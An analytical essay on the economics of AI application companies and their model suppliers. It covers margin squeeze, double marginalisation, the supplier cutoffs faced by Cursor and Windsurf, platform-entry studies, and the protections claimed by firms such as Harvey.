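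Outside tests support the claim about cost. Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2.5 a score of 63 on its coding index, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, with each model running in its own developer's coding tool. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Composer cost $0.44 per task and Opus $4.14. Composer also beat both rivals when they ran in Cursor's tool, so some of their lead came from their own developers' tools. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so that ranking is now out of date.

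Published prices show what a customer pays, which can differ a lot from what a model costs to run. Cursor sets Composer's price itself and could accept a thin margin to attract users, while the price of GPT-5.5 includes OpenAI's profit. A company that owns its model avoids paying another developer's profit, but the cost per task leaves out the cost of training. Cursor reports in *Composer* that its own additional training used 85% of the computing that went into Composer 2.5, nearly six times as much as went into the open-weight model Cursor started from.

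When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April, it said it wanted to train even larger models but was "bottlenecked by compute". The two companies then began training a much bigger model from scratch. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the coding tool was renamed Grok Build at the end of November. In December, the tool still offered Composer 2.5 as its "most price efficient" model.

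### How long does a lead last?

The table shows how long it took for general models to overtake four specialised ones in published tests.

| Specialised model | General model that overtook it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | none |
| Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4 with careful prompts, November 2023 | 6 months |
| Med-Gemini, spring 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | about 5 months |
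| Harvey's custom model, by April 2024 | several, by spring 2025 | about a year |

These intervals are rough. GPT-4 was already available when Google published Med-PaLM 2, and it lacked only a better prompting method. The cases are also well known, and a specialised model that keeps its lead in an obscure field attracts less attention. An investor in a language-based application could still reasonably plan on a lead in quality of a year or less. Tenet's August ranking may already be out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models.

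For tasks that mainly involve text or code, lower cost looks like a better reason to specialise than higher quality. A specialised model doesn't have to beat each new general model if it is already good enough for the job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, remark that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks. Quality remains a strong reason to specialise when the data are unusual, as with weather or DNA, or when a mistake costs far more than the computing.

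General models are getting cheaper too. In August, Elon Musk shared results from a newer version of CursorBench, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% at $2.81 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Musk isn't a neutral source, because his company makes Grok and had agreed to buy Cursor, which runs the test. Grok's cost per task was still about five times what Composer 2.5 cost on the earlier version.

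A company needs enough work for the savings from a specialised model to cover the cost of training it. Harvey used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost $1.1 million, excluding staff, expert data and failed experiments. If a company spent the same amount and saved $3 per task, roughly the difference in cost per task between Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5, it would need about 370,000 tasks to recover the money. That would take about five weeks at 10,000 tasks a day but two years at 500 a day, by which time a cheaper general model may be able to do the same work.

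## When the model supplier becomes a competitor

An application company usually buys models from a developer, even if it trains some of its own, and that developer can sell to the same customers. In the contract-review example, the legal AI company charges $1,000 a month and pays the developer $300 for tokens, which cost the developer $150 to process.

A model developer may take customers from a specialist legal program without intending to enter the legal market. If its next general assistant can turn an uploaded contract into a usable draft, some law firms will cancel that program.

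The developer can also deliberately enter the market with its own contract-review product. If it charges $600, it keeps $450 after the cost of running the model. The legal AI company can match that price but keeps only $300, because it still pays $300 for tokens. Economists call it a margin squeeze when a supplier sells cheaply to the final customer while charging its rivals full price for something they need.

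Raising the token price has a similar effect. An increase from $300 to $500 a month would cut the legal AI company's gross margin from 70% to 50%. The developer can also limit access by ending the contract, rationing tokens or keeping its newest model for its own product.

### Why a supplier wants the whole margin

A standard example from economics shows the incentive. Suppose the share of customers who buy at price *p* is Q = 1 − *p*, so everyone buys at a price of 0 and nobody buys at 1. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the model and the application cost nothing to produce.

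A single firm that owns both earns *p*(1 − *p*). Its earnings peak at 1/4, when the price is 1/2 and half the customers buy.

If the firm is split into a developer and an application company, the developer charges the application company *w* for each unit. The application company then picks the *p* that maximises (*p* − *w*)(1 − *p*), which is (1 + *w*)/2, so sales are (1 − *w*)/2. The developer knows this and sets *w* at 1/2 to maximise its earnings, *w*(1 − *w*)/2. The application company charges 3/4 and sells to a quarter of the customers. The developer earns 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the application company earns (3/4 − 1/2) × 1/4 = 1/16.

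| | Final price | Customers who buy | Developer earns | Application company earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined firm | 1/2 | 1/2 | | | 1/4 |
| One developer, one application company | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Several equal developers, one application company | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With two separate firms, customers pay more and the firms together earn less than with a single firm, because each adds a margin without counting the sales the other loses. Economists call this double marginalisation.

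A merger solves this problem. The application company is worth 1/16 to its owners, but buying it raises the developer's profit by 1/8, from 1/8 to 1/4. Any purchase price between 1/16 and 1/8 therefore leaves both sides better off.

A developer can also gain by building a rival product, even a mediocre one. If every customer would pay only a fraction *v* as much for the developer's version as for the application company's product, a developer that cuts the application company off and sells its own version earns *v*/4. That is more than 1/8 whenever *v* is above one half, before subtracting the cost of building the product.

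Competition among developers protects the application company, as the last row of the table shows. If several developers sell equally good models, they undercut one another until the token price falls to cost, which is zero in this example, and the application company keeps everything. A developer that cut it off would gain nothing, because the application company would buy elsewhere and still have the better product. In practice, developers' models differ, so application companies fall somewhere between the second and third rows.

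The firms can also avoid the double margin by contract. The developer could charge a fixed fee of 5/32 and nothing per token. The application company would then set the price at 1/2, earn 1/4 and keep 3/32 after the fee, so both firms would earn more than before. Anthropic's discounts for customers who commit to minimum payments over several years go partway toward this arrangement.

### What holds a supplier back

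A developer that starts competing with its customers loses some of its existing sales to them. Suppose it earns $150 a month per lawyer from legal AI companies that serve 10,000 lawyers, or $1.5 million a month in total. Its own product then wins 2,000 of those lawyers at $450 a month each, or $900,000. If the legal AI companies keep buying tokens for the other 8,000, the developer earns another $1.2 million, for a total of $2.1 million. But if they move half of that work to a rival developer, the total falls back to $1.5 million, and the developer still has to pay the engineers and sales staff who build and sell the new product.

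The loss may spread beyond law. A medical or accounting software company that sees the developer compete with its legal software customers has a reason to sign with a second supplier. Developers appear to care about these accounts. *The Power of Defaults*, an undated article by Palazzolo in The Information, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google courting application companies such as Cursor, since the model an application offers by default gets much of the use.

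Expertise is a further obstacle, although the services firms that OpenAI and Anthropic have started could supply some of it.

Antitrust law probably restrains developers less than founders would like. American law generally allows a company to choose its customers, and in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected margin-squeeze claims against a supplier that has no duty to sell to its rivals. European courts do treat a margin squeeze as an abuse, but only by a dominant company, and dominance is hard to prove while several developers sell comparable models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave but not those whose provider drops them. The authorities would have more power over a developer that wanted to buy a large application company than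 over one that built a rival to it.

### Cursor and its suppliers

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, has faced nearly all of this. It built Cursor by modifying VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, and the product became popular partly because users could choose among different developers' models. According to Dotan (2025), in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*, OpenAI invested in Anysphere's seed round and once tried to buy the company. By August 2025, Anysphere was running up huge bills with Anthropic.

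It is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue has come from Cursor. Amplifying, a website that indexes company data, repeats a report that Cursor once supplied 40–50% of it. This figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that two customers each supplied 12% in 2025, unless it covers a short, early period.

Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* explains that, besides sales, Anthropic gained a higher-margin product and its own data on how programmers work, which Cursor had been collecting until then. OpenAI sells a similar agent, Codex. So part of what Cursor's users paid went to two companies that were trying to replace it.

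Both could also charge less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays two estimates that Forbes reported. In an internal analysis, Cursor found that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code could use up to $2,000 of computing, and a person who had seen later analyses put it at about $5,000. These are ceilings, and most subscribers presumably use far less. If the estimates are based on published token prices, they also overstate what Anthropic spends. At a gross margin of around 85%, tokens priced at $5,000 would cost about $750 to produce. But Cursor would have to pay closer to the published price for the same tokens, which is how a margin squeeze works. Cursor also lost money on its own consumer subscriptions, though it made money on business plans.

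By March 2026 many people in the industry expected the squeeze on Cursor to succeed. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were leaving for Claude Code, that several startups in one Cursor investor's portfolio were dropping the product, and that Cursor's head of engineering had left. Yet *SpaceX x Cursor*, a PitchBook note (Granda, 2026), put Cursor's run-rate revenue in April at $2 billion. In June, *SpaceX' surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026) put it at $4 billion. Cursor's revenue kept growing even though two of its suppliers were also strong rivals. These figures do not measure profit, and nobody can observe how fast Cursor would have grown without Claude Code.

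Cursor's best protection was its freedom to switch between model suppliers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Cursor offered it the same day, which gave users an alternative to Anthropic's Claude. Cursor's own Composer models, built on open weights, then gave it another option if both suppliers became too expensive. Granda called this freedom Cursor's "strongest moat" and warned in April that a sale to SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, would presumably end it by pushing Cursor towards xAI's Grok models.

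SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November, and that Cursor would get none of its future models, starting with Astra. In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company explains that its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gives distrust of Elon Musk's companies as the reason. Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, according to the notice, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. (The violation was distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.)

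OpenAI also competes with Cursor through Codex, which the notice doesn't mention. The research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal makes access to models a competitive weapon. Distrust and rivalry may both have contributed to the decision. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including more than a year when the two sold competing products, so the change of owner clearly mattered.

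The immediate loss was small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of its traffic, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), published by a content-marketing firm. Truell had an incentive to understate the loss, and a share of traffic doesn't measure lost revenue. Still, programmers could keep using the supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

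Losing Anthropic would have been far worse, since Claude was the most used family of models in Cursor. The day after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown announced that it would add computing capacity to support Cursor and looked forward to working with SpaceX, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026). Brown gave no reasons, but State of AI suggests two: the revenue from Cursor and the computing capacity that Anthropic has rented from SpaceX since May. It also notes that Anthropic's terms bar customers from building competing products, so Anthropic had wider grounds to leave than OpenAI did. Cursor kept its main supplier partly because of a rental agreement it does not control.

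In exchange, Cursor became part of the same company as a model developer and its chips. Cursor (2026) promised customers "more capable models at lower cost" when the sale closed, as the double-margin example predicts when two firms merge. But the example has only one developer. Cursor used models from several, and merging with one gave the others a reason to treat it as a rival. SpaceX also expects Cursor's data to improve Grok, which other developers won't want to help with.

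Change-of-ownership clauses like OpenAI's matter to investors even if no supplier ever uses one. Model developers are among the most likely buyers of a successful application company. If a sale to one of them lets the others cancel their contracts, the buyer may offer less because the product could be weaker without the others' models.

### Windsurf

Windsurf, another AI coding company, had less time to prepare. In early June 2025 it revealed that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The press had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing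 capacity.

The capacity shortage can't have been Anthropic's main reason for turning away Windsurf, which was about to join a competitor. A shortage would force Anthropic to turn some customer away, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had offered to pay for full capacity and Anthropic had refused, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news round-up. In May, Anthropic had also given Windsurf no direct access to its new Claude 4 models, while Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot all seemed to have them from the first day, according to The American Bazaar.

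Windsurf quickly found other suppliers for the older Claude models but not for Claude 4, so its users had to connect their own Anthropic accounts to use it. Switching suppliers works well when many cloud firms host the model or a close substitute exists, but badly for a new model that customers ask for by name.

The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Anthropic had therefore restricted Windsurf's access to Claude over a rumoured sale that never happened. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted at the time that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone publicly knew.

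Windsurf lost access within days, while Cursor got 76 days' notice. The difference came largely from what each had negotiated, since OpenAI gave Cursor the maximum notice in their contract. Before buying into an application company, an investor can ask to see how much notice each supplier must give, whether a sale of the company lets the supplier cancel, and whether the contract covers future models or only current ones.

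### The share fall of February 2026

Investors in listed companies also became alarmed early in 2026. On 30 January, Anthropic released a set of plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Each plugin combined instructions and connections to other software for one kind of job, such as sales, finance or law. The legal plugin could review contracts and sort non-disclosure agreements.

On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by about 16%. RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, fell by about 14% and Wolters Kluwer by about 13%. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares lost about 6%. Bloomberg estimated the day's total loss, including financial companies, at around $285 billion.

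Shares in legal-data companies fell more than twice as much as software shares overall, so investors weren't only selling technology shares in general. They seem to have become more worried about legal information in particular, within days of a developer showing interest in it.

But a share price combines a company's prospects in every possible future into one number. A 16% fall could mean that investors saw a new 16% chance of the company becoming worthless, a 32% chance of it losing half its value, or a near-certainty of somewhat lower profits. It also doesn't show who would benefit. If AI makes legal databases less valuable, the gains might go to Anthropic, or to an application company such as Harvey that takes over the databases' customers. Harvey raised $550 million later in the year, so at least its own investors did not expect the plugin to put it out of business.

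The investors who sold shares were reacting to what Anthropic might do next, not to business already lost. The plugins were mostly text files of instructions that a competent law firm could have written itself, and no Thomson Reuters customer could have cancelled a long contract over them by the following Tuesday. The sellers may have been right, but one day's trading is poor evidence either way, and even weaker evidence about small private companies that own no databases.

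### What happened on older platforms

Amazon and Google have been competing with the businesses that depend on them for much longer, and economists have measured the results.

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied Amazon's marketplace, where outside sellers offer products beside Amazon's own. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products in 22 subcategories that only outside sellers were offering. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It was more likely to start selling products that were already successful, and less likely to start selling those that took sellers more effort to grow. To estimate the effects, the researchers compared the products Amazon started selling with similar ones it didn't. Demand for the products rose and customers paid less for shipping, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

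Amazon's entry rate of 3% in ten months understates the risk to a venture fund, because the average includes many products that hardly anyone bought, and Amazon targeted the successful ones. A fund depends on a few big winners, and those are the companies a supplier would want to copy.

*Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) tracks Android apps before and after Google became likely to release a competing product, and compares them with apps that faced no such threat. The threatened developers reduced innovation on those apps, measured by updates, by about 5% and raised prices by about 2%. They shifted their effort to new apps and to others that Google had not threatened. This shift may not have hurt users much, since many of the threatened apps already did similar things.

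Another Android study, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018), suggests the opposite. It analysed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Rival photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update, apparently because Google's launch drew more users' attention to photography apps in general. Something similar may have happened in coding, where Claude Code and Cursor grew at the same time.

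These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size. Amazon could enter a market by stocking a product a factory already made, whereas a developer that wants to replace a legal or insurance product has to build and support one. Amazon's sellers also reached their customers through Amazon, while an application company usually has its own contracts with customers and can replace the underlying model. These differences make application companies safer than Amazon's sellers were.

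Other differences make AI application startups less safe. An improvement in a general model can affect hundreds of applications at once, whereas Amazon had to choose its products one by one. An Android developer with ten apps could shift effort from one to another after Google's entry, but a startup that raised $50 million to sell one product has no obvious alternative to work on. None of the three studies measured what investors lost, and a 5% fall in updates could mean that most apps carried on as before and a few closed.

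### Will developers stop at general tasks?

In the Amazon study, Amazon tended not to compete with the products that needed the most effort from their sellers. Joe Schmidt, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, predicts much the same for AI. His *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road* (2026) divides applications by what makes them better. Writing, coding and image-making applications improve directly as the model improves, so the money a model developer spends on training also improves its own products. Schmidt calls these applications the Yellow Brick Road and advises founders to avoid them. A startup that connects someone else's model to Google Drive and Slack is selling what is already sold by OpenAI and Anthropic, which have better margins and better-known names.

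Schmidt expects specialised companies to win in work that involves many steps, old computer systems and approval from several people. The essay compares searching a company's files, which takes one step and does little harm if it fails, with revising a contract to match three years of a law firm's precedents, which takes dozens of steps and needs a partner's approval. Much of the difficulty is unrelated to the model. Prabhav Jain, who runs the sales software company 11x, gives the example of not sending a sales pitch to an existing customer, which is hard when the customer has dozens of subsidiaries and an out-of-date entry in the sales database. Jain estimates that about half of any real workflow is ordinary software of this kind, which general-purpose AI developers are no better at writing than anyone else.

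According to Aman Gour of FurtherAI, two insurance companies with seemingly identical processes can differ over which risks they refer to a manager and which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Employees often don't write these things down, so models can't learn them from public text. Schmidt adds that an application company can choose among all developers' models, take responsibility for an industry's rules, and concentrate on one group of customers, while a developer has to serve everyone. The essay also cites as evidence the services businesses that OpenAI and Anthropic have started, since they would have little reason to spend billions on people who adapt models to each customer if the next model would do it anyway.

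Schmidt concedes that betting against better models has been "a pretty bad trade" so far. The best reply, *Two Ways to Win in the Post-software Era* (2025) by Sumeet Singh, a former partner at the same firm, starts from that concession. Singh thinks most founders of specialist AI tools are building them as they would have built ordinary software ten years ago, and that this is a trap. Singh relies on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods backed by more computing have repeatedly beaten systems that experts had built their own knowledge into. On this view, the elaborate software around a model makes up for weaknesses that later models won't have.

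Because errors compound over the steps of a task, a small gain in reliability can make much of that software unnecessary. Over 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 55% of tasks without a mistake, but at 99.9% it completes 97%. A job can therefore move from the territory Schmidt considers safe to the developers' without becoming any simpler.

The services businesses may show that developers can't yet do complex work with a model alone, but they also place the developers' engineers inside banks and insurers, where they can learn the unwritten rules. Schmidt's claim that developers lack this knowledge will become less true with each project. January's legal plugin was another small step off the Yellow Brick Road.

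The introduction to an episode of The a16z Show, the podcast of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, raises the possibility that model developers will "consume the entire application layer" if they can raise three times as much as all the companies built on their models combined. It is unclear whether they have reached that ratio. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised about 1.6 times as much as all other American AI companies together, based on PitchBook's total, but those others include rival developers, so the ratio to application companies alone is higher. The developers' ambitions are large enough to include applications. According to *There will be no god model*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion, close to the yearly output of the American economy. Foundation Capital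 rejects the idea that one general model will absorb all of that work.

Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in this argument because it invests in application companies. Schmidt's practical advice comes partly from founders the firm has backed, and the essay ends by inviting more founders to get in touch. The firm also backed Cursor, whose business is writing code, the first item on Schmidt's list of tasks that best suit AI developers. Cursor's investors did well from the sale, so a company that takes on such a task can still reward its investors if it grows fast enough and an AI developer wants to buy it.

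Schmidt's dividing line seems a fair description of what developers find easy in 2026. A developer can't learn an insurer's unwritten rules or take legal responsibility for a mistake just by improving its models, so the line probably won't disappear. But it can move a long way during the life of a venture fund, and the companies closest to it are the first that developers can compete with.

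## Who keeps the profit, and what protects an application company

The company that invents a product often isn't the one that profits from it. In the early 1970s the British firm EMI developed the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, but hospitals also needed training and repairs, which EMI was slow to provide. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had staff to train hospitals and make repairs. They could also take EMI's scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, EMI's scanner business collapsed and another company had to rescue EMI.

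Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains such cases by asking how easily rivals can copy an invention and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it. If a patent or secrecy prevents copying, the inventor has time to build or rent the assets it lacks. If copying is easy, the profit tends to go to the owners of the complementary assets, provided those assets are scarce. Factories that can make any running shoe aren't scarce, so the inventor of a new shoe can hire one cheaply. GE, however, had experienced sales and repair staff for hospital equipment, who were scarce.

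In AI, either kind of company could end up like EMI. A developer may build a model that others soon match, while application companies have the customers. An application company may also design a clever product that anyone can copy, while only one developer has a model good enough to run it.

### Sharing $80

Suppose an AI product does a piece of work worth $100 to the customer. Delivering it costs $20, made up of $12 to run the model and $8 for the application company's hosting, checking and support. The table shows who keeps the remaining $80, depending on which companies have close rivals, meaning rivals that could do the same job equally well at the same cost.

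| Who has close rivals | Developer charges | Customer pays | Developer keeps | Application company keeps | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the application company | $92 | $100 | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the developer | $12 | $100 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Neither | $52 | $100 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Both | $12 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $80 |

If neither the application company nor the general-purpose developer has a rival, the split depends on bargaining, and the table uses an equal split. Competition pushes the price down to cost when both have rivals, so the customer keeps all the gain. AI could therefore be extremely useful while investors in both kinds of company earn very little.

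Most rivals are somewhat worse. Suppose developers compete, so the model costs $12, and a rival application does work worth $70 to the customer. The rival could charge as little as $20, which would leave the customer $50 better off. To match that, the better application can charge no more than $50, and it keeps $30. If the rival improves and its work is worth $95, the better application keeps only $5. An application company's profit therefore depends on its lead over the customer's next-best option, which may be a general assistant the customer already pays for.

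The example treats the cost of computing as fixed. If chips are scarce, their suppliers can charge more than $12 and take part of the $80.

### What economists expect in AI

In 2024, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's ideas to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They doubted that patents would protect developers much, since Google's researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Developers could protect themselves better by keeping their weights and training methods secret. They also listed six complementary assets: computing power for training, systems for serving users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from users. They predicted that a few developers would control most of these and confine newcomers to applications.

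That prediction assumes the six assets stay scarce and hard to share. A leak tested part of that assumption in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's Llama model online a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from startups and universities were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so having the weights did not make up for lacking the other assets.

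Azoulay and his co-authors thought one "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, might keep the market open by continuing to release models with downloadable weights. They warned that Meta could stop. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights, but by then Chinese developers were giving away strong models of their own.

Azoulay and colleagues describe the outlook for applications as "somewhat brighter", but they mean for competition and new ideas, not profits. If hundreds of startups can enter a market easily, most of the $80 goes to customers.

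### Two models of the supply chain

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how open a developer should make its model, where openness can mean anything from good documentation to downloadable weights. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, which encourages an application company to use it. But some of the same information will help that company adapt a competitor's model later.

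Their model has an established developer, one application company, and a second developer that arrives in the second of two periods. While using the established developer's model, the application company learns how to get good results from it. The application company stays with its supplier when *kQ* ≥ *η*, where *k* is the strength of that learning, *Q* is the amount of use in the first period and *η* is the developer's openness. This means it stays if its experience with the old model saves at least as much work as the public information saves on the new one.

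The table applies the paper's formulas to the numbers in one of its illustrations, in which the application company earns 5 for each unit of use. Profits are in arbitrary units and cover both periods.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | First-period fee | Openness | Does the application company stay? | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | No | 7.8 | 35.5 |
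| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes | 9.0 | 40.5 |

When learning is weak, the developer can't keep its customer at a reasonable cost, so it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. When learning is very strong, it cuts the fee to encourage heavy use, because that experience will keep the customer from leaving.

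The application company's profit is lowest in the middle row, at little more than half its level with weaker learning. There, its tie to the supplier is strong enough for the supplier to hold it back but too weak to earn it a discount.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the two developers' models are equally good and that the application company can't reuse its experience on a new model. When Xu and colleagues let some of the experience carry over, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer. Many application companies already use several models, so some of their experience probably carries over. An investor could ask a company how much of its testing and adaptation work would still be useful if it changed models.

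The paper models only one application company, so it can't show what happens when two compete. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two competing companies, using Harvey and Thomson Reuters as the example, and a single developer that supplies both. The developer sets one price for training its model further on a company's data and another for using the result. The two companies then decide how much data to prepare, and finally what to charge their customers.

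If customers start to care more about differences in quality, both application companies spend more on training, so neither gets ahead, and the developer raises its price for training. This always increases the developer's profit and reduces the application companies' profits. Stronger price competition can increase the application companies' profits. It gives them less reason to pay for training, so the developer lowers its price for it, and they may save more on training than they lose by selling their products for less.

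Cheaper computing always helps the developer, but it doesn't always help the application companies. When training is expensive to begin with, a fall in its cost can lead both companies to prepare more data without giving either an advantage.

All of this assumes that both companies must use the same supplier. Harvey has since trained Tenet on an open-weight model, and competing developers would have less power to raise their prices. Qian and colleagues' findings are therefore most relevant to markets where only one model is good enough.

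### Six claimed protections

Application companies and their investors usually argue that something besides the model will keep rivals away. Menlo Ventures' *Software Finally Gets to Work* (2026) proposes a useful test. If a rival copied the founders and the code today and had access to the same models, why wouldn't it do just as well? Menlo answers with examples that include many of its own investments, so the essay is a good list of possible protections but weak evidence that any of them work.

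**Private data** can make a product better in ways a new rival can't quickly match. PermitFlow handles building permit applications and learns from them which documents thousands of American municipalities accept. But a rival may find a substitute for the data, as Harvey did when it trained Tenet without its customers' documents. Confidentiality also limits what a company can learn. Menlo thinks the best data combine lessons from many customers, but a law firm wants a guarantee that nothing learned from its files will help a competitor.

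Licensed data has a mixed record. OpenEvidence, a medical tool that Menlo backs, has partnerships with leading medical journals, which Menlo believes create trust that no technical advance can replace. But general models beat OpenEvidence in the December 2025 comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues.

**Fit with daily work** means that a product does part of the job and adapts to the customer's habits. Rogo drafts memos and finds comparable deals for investment banks, and over time it learns how each bank likes its analyses. A bank that replaced it would have to teach another product the same things. This protection weakens if someone else will do the teaching. According to Peterson, Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to set up AI inside other companies. A better model may also learn a bank's habits from its old files.

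**Regulatory approval** keeps out rivals that don't have it, however good their models are. It is most useful in medicine, where some products need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before anyone can sell them. A developer can apply for approval too, but must spend time and money on each product. Regulation can also hurt the company it seems to protect. In 1977 the American government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market for scanners just as EMI's rivals were catching up.

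**Responsibility for errors** can be part of what a company sells. Crosby is a law firm, so its customers buy finished legal work instead of software. Suppose a company promises to pay for mistakes on the $100 job, and a serious mistake costs $2,000 on average. If one job in 100 goes wrong, the promise costs $20 a job and leaves $60 of the $80. If four in 100 go wrong, it costs the full $80. A company can make this promise more safely if it knows its error rate. But a fault in a new model could cause the same mistake in thousands of contracts at once, and a large developer has more money to cover the losses. Private companies rarely publish what they pay out for errors, so outsiders can't easily tell whether these promises are profitable.

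**Sales channels** are perhaps the form of protection with the best historical evidence. Besides GE's success with scanners, Teece describes the market for heart pacemakers, where the products were easy to copy and so the companies with the best specialised marketing won. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after the patents on their formulations expired, helped by their brands and distribution. A startup can build such a channel in a narrow market that larger companies have neglected. In other markets, its rivals may have a better one. Microsoft already sells software to most large companies, and Thomson Reuters sells to law firms.

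**Switching costs** are what a customer must spend to leave. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for each of 500 lawyers, and moving to another product would cost $1.5 million in retraining, copying files and rebuilding connections to other software. Moving to a rival that charges $900 would save the firm $600,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay off, so many firms wouldn't bother. Moving to a rival that charges $700 would save $1.8 million a year and pay off in ten months. Switching costs therefore let a company charge somewhat more than its rivals, but not much more.

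AI may also reduce switching costs, since an agent can copy files and rebuild connections. Menlo concedes that some companies found at renewal that their customers could leave more easily than the companies had thought. Switching costs also don't help a company win new customers. Rivals that expect customers to stay for years have a reason to offer large discounts at the start, which can use up much of the later profit.

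### Harvey

Harvey shows how several of these protections work together. Winston Weinberg, a lawyer, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded the company in 2022 and got access to GPT-4 before its public release. The large law firm Allen & Overy, now A&O Shearman, let them experiment inside the firm and then gave Harvey to 3,500 of its lawyers.

Harvey has grown quickly. Its annualised revenue was $350 million in August 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*. In September, when investors put in another $550 million at a valuation of about $15.5 billion, Weinberg announced that annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million. The company also claims more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the 100 largest law firms and a fifth of the Fortune 500, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*.

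Stanciuc compares this with March, when Harvey had 1,300 customers, about half the revenue and a valuation of $11 billion. On those figures, its valuation rose more slowly than its revenue, going from roughly 55 times revenue to 39 times. Average revenue per customer also seems to have fallen, from around $150,000 to $133,000, possibly because the newer customers are smaller.

Stanciuc argues that law firms are unlikely to keep paying for software they don't use. That is reasonable, but more than half of Harvey's customers have joined since March. If they signed contracts for a year or longer, they haven't yet had to decide whether to renew.

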